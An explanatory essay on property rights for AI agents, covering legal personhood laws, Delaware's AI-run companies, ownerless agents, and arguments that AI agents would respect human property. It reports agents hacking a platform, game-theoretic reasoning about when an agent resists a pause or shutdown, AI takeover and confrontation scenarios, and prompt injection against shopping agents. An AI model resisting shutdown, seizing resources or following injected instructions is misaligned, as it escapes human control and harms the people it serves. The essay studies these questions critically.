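A refundable deposit ties up money for each extra agent. If the deposit is 100 credits per agent and borrowing costs 1% a month, nine extra agents cost the studio 9 credits a month and bring in 48 more chips every night. The deposit would have to reach 16,000 credits per agent before the nine stopped being profitable, and a small firm might not be able to afford that for even one agent. Deposits are more useful against misconduct, since the operator can keep a rule-breaking agent's deposit without finding out who is behind the agent.

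Verified identity ties each agent to a person or company. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026. The service is meant to let people check who is behind an agent, much as domain names and security certificates let them check who is behind a website. It would make allocating shares per principal practical on a larger scale, but people could still rent out their verified names.

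| Rule | What the studio gets with ten agents | How it could still get more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per agent | 80 chips | Register more agents |
| Equal share per agent, with a deposit of 100 credits | 80 chips, with 1,000 credits tied up | Register more agents, if it has the money |
| Equal share per principal | 32 chips | Set up shell companies |
| Equal share per verified principal | 32 chips | Pay others for the use of their names |

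### The law in late 2026

AI agents can't currently own property, so whatever an agent controls belongs to someone else or to nobody, and courts don't have to decide which of its copies is the owner. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems can't hold property, act as trustees or bear responsibility because they lack legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own. McCullagh draws on British, Australian and American law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

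This often leaves somebody to sue. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because about 700 of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Lopez points out that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. McCullagh finds a gap in liability when an outsider hijacks an agent, because the agent's developer or user is ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. McCullagh suggests considering compulsory insurance or liability without fault.

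Some US states, including Idaho in 2022, have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personality. Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather, or to recognise it in them. Its definition of personhood also covers the rights of legal persons other than individuals, so a Utah agency couldn't treat an AI system as a kind of corporation either.

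In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states that had passed or introduced such laws by June 2026. Oklahoma's House had approved its bill 94 to 2. Rost objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a review if the science changes. A court challenge to Utah's law was pending at the time.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, one of the bills then pending, would bar AI systems from owning anything and give their assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If one company developed the studio's agent, the studio deployed it and a contractor runs it, the bill doesn't settle which of them gets the agent's earnings, or what happens to the earnings if none of them can be found. The bill's sponsor told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible,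 "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would likewise exclude AI from the definition of a person, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a similar plan in Kentucky.

### Delaware's companies run by agents

Ohio's bill would also prevent AI systems from managing companies. Delaware, however, is considering a trial of companies that an AI agent must manage. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give each "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, an agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called its member. Under the draft, the company would own the assets, although some news reports suggest that the agent would.

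This gives fairly clear answers to most of the hard cases. A copy of the agent would have no authority unless the member designated it as manager. The member could retrain the agent, but the company's operating agreement would have to accurately summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the company and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If the company lost its member, it would dissolve and pay its debts. The agent would have to record every action, though a record of payments to other agents wouldn't necessarily reveal who controlled those agents. An AIC couldn't own another AIC, but a firm might still set up several through different subsidiaries if the state's committee approved them.

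Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity gives people harmed by an agent a definite target for their claims. Critics see a risk that the real owners will escape liability. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes the law professor David Hoffman's concern about "outsourcing liability". Another law professor, Christopher Bruner, told WHYY there was no overarching plan for dealing with the harm such companies could do.

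The draft is unclear on this point. Suppose the state requires at least $100,000 of capital, an AIC has $300,000, and its agent causes $2 million of damage. The member generally isn't liable if the company had adequate capital at the time, so the victims might get only $300,000. But the member must also keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities plus the required minimum, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make the member cover the remaining $1.7 million. However, another clause protects members from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If that clause prevails, the critics' objection is much stronger. The member would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

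Quinn's (2026) *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* reports that the proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. WHYY reported that lawmakers were expected to consider it in January. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it on 26 October.

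The trial would last 30 months. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's two authors are the state official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. That makes outside scrutiny more important, but many of the trial's records would be exempt from public disclosure, and companies couldn't appeal the committee's decisions in court.

### When nobody can find the owner

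Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that traditional property law can assign ownership of autonomous agents, and that the right doctrine depends on whether an agent can be traced to someone. If it can, Fagan would use accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it or becomes attached to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calves. If the drug firm's agent made copies without instructions, the firm would own the copies and their earnings. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested instead that nobody owns such copies, because no human told the agent to make them.

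Fagan's main example of an untraceable agent is an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If somebody lost the record of who owned it, it would keep running, but tax authorities wouldn't know whom to tax. Some owners might lose the record deliberately. An ownerless tax-filing service, for instance, could undercut competitors because it paid no tax.

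Fagan would find new owners for such agents. If the software is on a server that only one firm uses, that firm gets it, again by accession. If it is on a shared cloud service, Fagan generally prefers first possession, the rule that an ownerless thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. Here, that is the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If capturing the agent costs more than the agent is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. For example, if capture costs 50 and the agent will earn its new owner 20, a bounty of more than 30 would make capture worthwhile.

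An abandoned agent can be hard to tell from a neglected one. In law, abandonment normally requires an intention to give something up, and a firm that hasn't checked on its agent for months may still want it. A rule that rewards whoever first breaks an agent's encryption also gives the studio a reason to delete the record that the delivery firm owns its agent, and then capture the agent. Bounties could backfire too, because someone who creates agents already has their keys and could release hundreds of apparently ownerless ones, collecting a bounty for each at almost no cost.

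The full problem is still hypothetical. Lopez writes that nobody has yet documented an agent moving to its own server with funds only it controlled, but that current technology would allow it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose holding some ownerless agents accountable for what they do. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society can separate, much as Schlager and Ostrom treated property as a bundle of separable rights. An agent could make contracts and face penalties without having the right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious.

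Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, then sell it to pay for the harm it caused. A court might similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would have to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Registration or a cryptographic address could make an agent addressable.

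But a ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time. If a court arrested one of a thousand copies of an agent, it would recover almost nothing and the other 999 would keep running. The agent's funds are a better target, but the court might need the key to seize them. Owners could also abuse the arrangement. The studio could hide its connection to an agent, leave it with 10 credits, and let anyone it harmed sue the agent. A court could reduce this risk by treating the agent as a defendant only after a serious search for its owner had failed, and by holding the owner liable if found later.

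### A reputation worth keeping

Some writers propose giving agents property of their own as a safety measure. The law professor Wulf Kaal has a narrower proposal, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). He considers what happens when an agent has earned a reputation record that it can lose, and leaves aside whether agents should have legal rights.

Suppose an agent's record will bring it work worth 100, cheating would gain it 30, and half of all cheats get caught and lose their records. An agent that cheats then loses 50 on average to gain 30, so it does better to be honest. But it has less to lose if somebody may wrongly destroy its record even when it is honest. Once the chance of that exceeds 40%, the average loss from cheating falls below 30, and the agent does better to cheat.

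Kaal also argues that a record can make an agent more willing to accept a temporary pause. Suppose a week's pause would reduce the value of the agent's future work from 100 to 90. If resisting carries a 60% chance of getting caught and losing everything, it is worth 40, so accepting the pause is better. If the pause is indefinite and the agent has only a 30% chance of resuming, accepting is worth 30 at most, so resisting is better. Wrongful destruction of the record also weakens the incentive to accept a pause, so Kaal thinks it matters who can prevent it, particularly when the person deciding would benefit from the destruction.

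The risk of losing a good record deters an agent from cheating only if the agent cares about its future work, and training may or may not make it care. If a thousand copies shared one record, each could also gain 30 by cheating once before anybody updated it, so together they would gain 30,000 while risking a record worth 100. An agent with a bad record could start again under a new name, and a retrained agent could benefit from a reputation that an earlier version had earned.

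Attaching the record to the principal would reduce these problems, because a firm can't replace its name as easily and has more to lose. But an agent would then have less reason of its own to accept a pause, unless it cared about its principal's reputation.

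## Would secure rights among AI agents protect human property?

Some writers expect that agents with property to lose would leave people's property alone too. They have in mind future AI agents that are more capable than people and pursue goals of their own instead of a principal's. Their argument has three steps:

1. Such agents will need secure property rights among themselves, so that they can trade and invest without constantly guarding what they have.
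2. If they took what humans own, each agent would have reason to fear that it might be next.
3. They therefore have a selfish reason to respect human property, even if they care nothing for humans.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. People choosing a foreign country to retire in would look for low prices and protection from theft, and wouldn't worry much about whether the locals shared their values. Hanson thinks humans should judge a world of far more capable robots the same way. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

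*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why the robots might obey that law. Anyone who wants to loot a minority has to recruit a majority without getting reported and punished. Those who join then belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will loot minorities.

Guive Assadi makes the fullest case that secure rights among AI agents would protect human property, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's private wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war over it. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but Assadi thinks the main one is that a seizure would make everyone else fear for their own property and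 stop working and investing.

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, so the collapse doesn't show what happens when a majority robs one distinct group and leaves everyone else's property alone.

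A simple calculation shows how much the agents would have to fear being next. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, and the agents divide it in proportion to what they already have. An agent with 100 then has 100/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a chance q that the agent later loses everything, it can expect

100 × (1 − q)/(1 − h)

This is more than 100 only if q is less than h. If humans own half of everything, the agents gain on average from seizing it unless each then faces at least a 50% chance of ruin. If humans own 1%, a 1% chance is enough to deter them. Human property would therefore be safest when it was a small share of the total, but humans also lose out if their share shrinks that far. The calculation ignores fighting and lost investment, both of which make seizure less attractive.

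Assadi thinks the argument holds only if there are many agents, none of them can overpower all the rest, and they still find it hard to coordinate. He also thinks it works much better if agents join the human economy gradually.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They consider agents of very roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Under current law, such an agent belongs to a company that can delete or retrain it at will. Each side can try to disempower the other permanently ("attack") or pursue its own goals ("ignore").

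| | Agent attacks | Agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, agent 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, agent 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans make the agent work for them, a one-sided attack that yields 5,000 in total, but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The agent does better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. But if the attack yields only 3,999, no division can leave both sides better off than those alternatives. The agent would also doubt that the promise would last,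 because humans give something up by keeping it.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI agents the right to make enforceable contracts. An agent might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side could sue if the other didn't deliver. The agent would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the attack might leave no court to enforce it, but small trades can be enforced and repeated. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack.

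These rights alone don't guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game they create is a stag hunt, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable. When trade is worth 5,001, a side does better to trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below about 0.1%. When the gains from 2,000 trades bring that value to 6,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights early, while AI agents are still weak, as a credible sign that humans intend to trade.

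The model also values future trades as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say relaxing this assumption would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking stays more profitable. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A discount that small may be realistic for agents that make thousands of trades a day, but not for ones that sell a vaccine every few years.

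Another assumption is that an attack always yields a total of 5,000, no matter how rich trade has made the other side. If humans saved their earnings and an attacker could seize them, the incentive to attack would grow with every trade.

Assadi departs from Salib and Goldstein in two ways. In his account, humans could live entirely off rents and dividends, without having anything to sell. He also expects property rights to improve agents' values, whereas Salib and Goldstein take agents' goals as given. He argues that if agents could demand wages, companies would recover their training costs only by producing agents that wanted to pay them back.

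The two arguments would therefore fail in different circumstances. Salib and Goldstein model all the agents as a single player, so their argument can work with only one agent, but it requires humans to stay useful to that agent. Assadi's argument requires more than one agent, but it can work even if humans are useless to them.

### One dominant agent, or several that merge

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that there will be many agents that need property rights. One agent might get far enough ahead to control everything. Several might fuse their minds to avoid competing, or jointly build a successor that represents all their goals. They don't claim that a single agent will definitely dominate, and they call this a hard question and a poor basis for a safety plan.

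Whether one agent pulls ahead depends partly on how fast software improves when AI does the research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each improvement can speed up the next. Assadi thinks there may be about an even chance that AI research has recently met this condition. But he puts the chance of explosive software progress at 5–10%, because there wouldn't be time to build many more chips or collect new data from the world.

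He also expected agents to join the economy gradually because their abilities were uneven. In early 2026, he pointed out that models could solve mathematical olympiad problems but struggled to book flights or shop online. Some of these gaps are closing quickly. For example, agents can now buy groceries.

A large number of agents might not amount to many separate decision-makers. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals could act as one. If one company's model ran most of the economy, its copies might have no more need of property among themselves than the planning and coding agents of a single firm.

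Agents with different goals might also learn to trust each other without property rights. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the agents could inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to check. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Agents could build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it. He expects agents to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

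### Drawing a line around humans

Even if there are many agents and they rely on property rights, they might respect each other's property and still take ours. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody who sees a farmer taking eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from neighbours. An agent that took a human's land might likewise remain a trustworthy partner to other agents.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts that a clear enough line between humans and AI agents would remove both of the protections it describes. Each agent considering looting humans would expect the other agents to join in, and none would expect to be the next victim. The paper therefore recommends a wide variety of robots, combinations of humans and robots, and one law for everyone. Humans already draw such a line in current law, which lets people but not AI agents own property.

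Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, suggested that property rights might instead depend on whether their holders do useful work. Assadi replied that weaker agents would see that such a rule threatened them too. Suppose there are three generations of agents, A, B and C, with C the most capable. The A agents are useful now but expect newer models to make them obsolete, after which they will own savings and produce nothing, just like humans.

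Assadi also considered whether agents could avoid obsolescence through continual upgrades. He asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan expected upgrading to be much easier for software. An agent could also hand its savings and goals to a newer model, and would then have little reason to fear retirement. The argument works best for agents that stay recognisably the same, can't keep up with newer models, and still want to own things later.

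The historical evidence is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. Robbing a minority therefore damaged trade more widely, but the Inquisition didn't stop, since it kept the assets and other people bore much of the loss.

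Slavery in the United States fits the objection better. Free citizens had fairly secure property for generations while the law let them own other people, who could generally own nothing themselves. The line between free and enslaved people was clear enough that most free white people had little reason to think they would be enslaved too.

Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee and other tribes from their lands in the 1830s was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars became more costly. But these effects came from the tribes' reaction, and Assadi doesn't say that settlers began to fear for their own land titles. The case therefore shows that victims who can fight back may be worth treating well, which is a different argument from the one about Alaska.

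He has better evidence that conquerors rarely take everything. The British left some Indian royal houses in possession of their lands, which they kept until 1948. He suggests that total expropriation is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one. He concedes that it may have been in the colonisers' interest in Tasmania, where there was a huge technological gap and no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with.

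Assadi also thinks that denying agents rights would encourage them to unite against humans, as enslaved people sometimes rose up against free people in general. If agents had rights and worked in mixed companies with humans, the division between the two groups would be less obvious. This is plausible, but it would help only while the division stayed unclear, and agents could presumably still tell which shareholders were human.

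### When human work is worth nothing

The main weakness in Salib and Goldstein's argument is that agents may have nothing to gain from trading with humans. Humans could sell land and other resources until they ran out. After that, their protection would depend on the value of their labour to agents.

Agents might still hire people even after becoming better than them at every job. Suppose repairing a server rack would take an agent two hours of chip time that could otherwise earn it $500 an hour. Hiring a slower human for $300 would save it $700. This is comparative advantage, and the saving grows as the agent's other work becomes more valuable.

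Whether secure rights among AI agents would protect human property depends on which resource is scarcest. If agents are short of chips, they can pay humans in other things, because people don't need AI chips to live. If they are short of energy, every person they keep alive uses up some of the supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that an agent in this position would do better to take control of the world's power supply and let humans starve. They add that a very capable agent might solve the energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips again.

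Human labour also has to be worth more than the trouble of dealing with humans. People are slow, and an agent might prefer a cheap robot that did the same repairs.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states the condition for peace without reference to trade. If an agent expects less from confrontation than from peace, humans can trust it and it will cooperate. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome. Wages, property and the fear of a fight can all make peace more attractive, but none matters much to an agent that can easily take everything.

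### Property as a means of taking more

An agent with its own money could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein identify three conditions under which property rights would make things worse. The agent must already be powerful enough to threaten humans but not to defeat them easily. It must be able to use its rights to become stronger, and it must become so strong that it neither fears a war nor gains from trade.

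These conditions are plausible, since a capable agent with money would have obvious ways to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights such an agent would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict and make it more destructive. But their reply assumes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and they mention that other games could describe it. If humans and agents would otherwise have left each other alone, giving the agents wealth could create a new danger.

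Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would also withhold rights to privacy and to make copies. Agents couldn't invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped the agent towards overwhelming power. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, which would hurt agents more than people.

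*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than earlier proposals and would give an advanced AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to run. The idea is that a violent takeover would not be worth the risk to a system whose survival was already secure. But it is unclear what ownership of weights would mean for a thousand identical copies, and an inalienable right to run could prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system.

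*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI systems could have rights and still be subject to shutdown. Courts already balance people's rights against other interests, and humans could shut down a system for good reason through due process. That would reassure humans, but an agent that expected to lose its case would have less reason to trust the courts. Due process also takes time, which humans might not have if the agent was already attacking.

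### When one side nearly always wins

The Hawk-Dove game can model a convention among unequal parties more formally. In the earlier example, a slot is worth 6 and the loser of a fight loses 10. A newcomer with a chance w of beating the holder can expect 6w − 10(1 − w) from a fight, which is positive once w exceeds 62.5%. Above that, the threat of a fight no longer gives the newcomer a reason to respect possession.

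*Avoiding the bullies*, by Foley and colleagues, adds a strength ranking to their earlier simulation, in which reinforcement learners visit each other and either fight or give way. If host and visitor both fight, the higher-ranked one gets a payoff of f and the other gets nothing. A learner that gives way to a fighter still gets 0.4.

When 20 learners met at random, everyone followed either respect for owners or its reverse as long as f was below 0.4. At 0.4, the strongest learner did at least as well by fighting a fighter as by giving way, and it became a bully that fought everyone. At around 0.7, the convention collapsed, and the top half always fought while the bottom half always gave way.

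When the learners could choose whom to visit, most of them kept to a convention however large f was. They avoided visiting the bullies, who never made up more than about 20% of the population. In another version, a learner's rank depended on its accumulated winnings. Bullies then lost visitors, earned less, fell in rank and became cooperative again. No learner stayed at the top rank for long, and wealth became more equal.

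Letting learners choose partners preserved the peace, but the convention that survived was again the one in which hosts give way to visitors. When there were also bullies, respect for owners never won out, because nearly every learner could find a weaker one to visit and defeat.

Humans would benefit in the same way only if they could avoid aggressive agents and those agents lost power as a result, and neither is assured. The learners could decide whom to visit but not who visited them, and even the weakest got 0.4 each time it gave way. A person who lost their land and savings couldn't live on payoffs from repeated visits. An agent that could do all its own work would lose nothing if every human refused to deal with it.

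Humans would be much safer if other agents joined the boycott. The simulation doesn't show that they would, since its learners responded only to their own payoffs and had no way to punish a bully for what it did to someone else. Assadi's argument requires agents to do that, or at least to become more wary of an agent that has robbed humans.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

Much depends on how many independent agents there are when they become able to overpower humans. A dozen companies' models with different goals and similar strength would support Assadi's case, but a single model with millions of copies would undermine it, as would a reliable way for agents to verify each other's intentions. It also matters whether older agents keep their property and identity when newer ones replace them, or pass everything on to the newer ones.

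Salib and Goldstein's case depends mainly on what agents still buy from people and what limits the agents' growth. If agents compete with humans for electricity and land and pay almost nothing for human labor, trade offers little protection. Humans' ability to inflict damage in a war matters to both arguments, because it can deter an attack even when nobody fears the precedent it would set.

Researchers could test the fear of being next on a small scale by letting groups of agents earn and invest credits, then allowing a majority to confiscate the savings of one group that no longer produced anything. In some runs, that group would carry a permanent label no other agent could acquire. In others, any agent might become unproductive later. If the remaining agents cut their investment or refused to take part only when they could end up in the same position, the protection would depend on agents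 seeing humans' situation as one they might share. If they did so even when the victims had a permanent label, that would be much better news for humans, provided the agents weren't just following rules against theft learned in training.

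## How humans could lose ground while their property is respected

People could fall behind even if AI agents always left human property alone, whether because each agent feared that its own property would be taken next, as Assadi argues, or for some other reason. Owners can make bad deals, and a fortune that grows more slowly than the economy becomes a smaller share of it.

### Bargaining through a weaker agent

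Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals without checking back with the employees. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

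Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller (13% of the $20.05 average price) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (12%). One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

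The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The stakes were low, though, and people may care more about which items they get than about a couple of dollars. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may have overestimated the price gap if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

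If a household spent $20,000 a year through a weaker agent and overpaid by 12%, it would lose $2,400 a year and never see the price a better agent would have got. Fixed prices would limit the loss. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that richer people and firms may have access to stronger agents, which would get them better deals.

Sellers can also try to manipulate a buyer's agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors. Some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or made alarming claims about competitors. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the agent, such as an order to always choose a particular restaurant.

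The researchers measured average payments to the manipulative business, out of a maximum of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to the manipulation. The average was usually below 1 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it was 1.6 for Gemini in one test of a stronger prompt injection. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to the manipulator.

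Even the models that resisted manipulation were too quick to accept an offer. Across all models, agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold, so a business could gain more from a faster server than from better food. Trading bots compete on speed in a similar way when they race for a place on a blockchain. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

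These models date from 2025 or earlier, the customers and businesses were invented, and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so current agents may do much better. Agents could also make people better off than they would be shopping alone. When the software gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the three best matches, they came close to the best possible result for customers.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

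People could get a fair price in every trade and still end up with a smaller share of total wealth. Suppose humans own 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth. If their holdings grow by 3% a year while total wealth grows by 20%, after twenty years they will own about 163 of 3,834 units. Their wealth will have grown by 81%, but their share will have fallen from 90% to about 4%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

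| Yearly growth of human holdings | Human holdings after 20 years | Share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 163 | 4% |
| 10% | 605 | 16% |
| 15% | 1,473 | 38% |
| 19% | 2,919 | 76% |
| 20% | 3,450 | 90% |

In the first row, the other holders' wealth has to grow from 10 units to 27 in the first year. Returns on their existing wealth could hardly produce that, so they would have to earn a great deal from work and save it, or found extremely profitable companies. But even with a slower start, if their wealth grew by a steady 30% a year, the human share would fall to 8%.

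For humans to lose ground, they must also be unable or unwilling to keep up. They might spend most of their returns and live well while their share shrank. Or they might be unable to invest in whatever grows fastest. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but the growth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. An index fund wouldn't have protected their share, because it holds established companies and misses most new ones.

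Millidge adds that humans could lose ground even if agents capture only a small part of new value. If 1% of the value in each round of growth goes to agents instead of the existing owners, and each round is much larger than the one before, the owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half of the value, which would more than halve their share in a single round. But in the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers were people too. If humans start the new companies and agents only work for them, the value that existing owners miss out on goes to other humans.

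So it matters who would own the other 96%. Agents can't own property under current law, so the owners would have to be people, governments, trusts or companies, and most companies ultimately belong to people. Humanity as a whole could fall to 4% only if the law let agents own things or a vast amount of wealth ended up without a human owner, like Fagan's automated newsletter on a much larger scale. Otherwise, a few very rich people would own most of the rest, and the 4% would be everyone else's share. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains.

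Whether people with 81% more wealth are better off depends on prices. If the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, their wealth would buy only about a twentieth as much land as before. This would hurt tenants, but not people who already owned their land, unless they had to sell it.

### Who owns the capital after full automation?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel expect people who own capital to become extremely rich. Today, extra machines make workers more valuable, because someone has to operate them. As capital accumulates, wages rise and returns fall, which limits how far the owners can pull ahead. Once AI and robots can do that work, this limit disappears and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth then end up with almost everything.

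Shareholders in AI companies would presumably do very well, but most people own little of what would become more valuable. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house is no use for building robots. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

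*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models the problem more formally. In one scenario, automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without automation because they depend on wages.

In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will remain the main owners. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, since they would be the best investors. He is less worried about inequality between humans. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while somebody else owned galaxies, as long as he could enjoy it in peace. But he agrees that people often have good reason to fear inequality, because great wealth turns into power.

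### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. If AI fills these roles instead, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, even if elections still take place and property titles stay valid.

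Their main historical example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise have little to lose by ignoring its voters. Automating the police and army would also replace the people who might refuse an order. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so a government's source of revenue doesn't by itself determine how it treats people.

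Humans could lose ground even if no AI agent seeks power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide much, from an absolute one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Property rights would not prevent the absolute loss, since those businesses would be paying the market price.

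Owning capital may not give people much influence either. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems. Humans could lose practical control long before their share of the economy fell below half.

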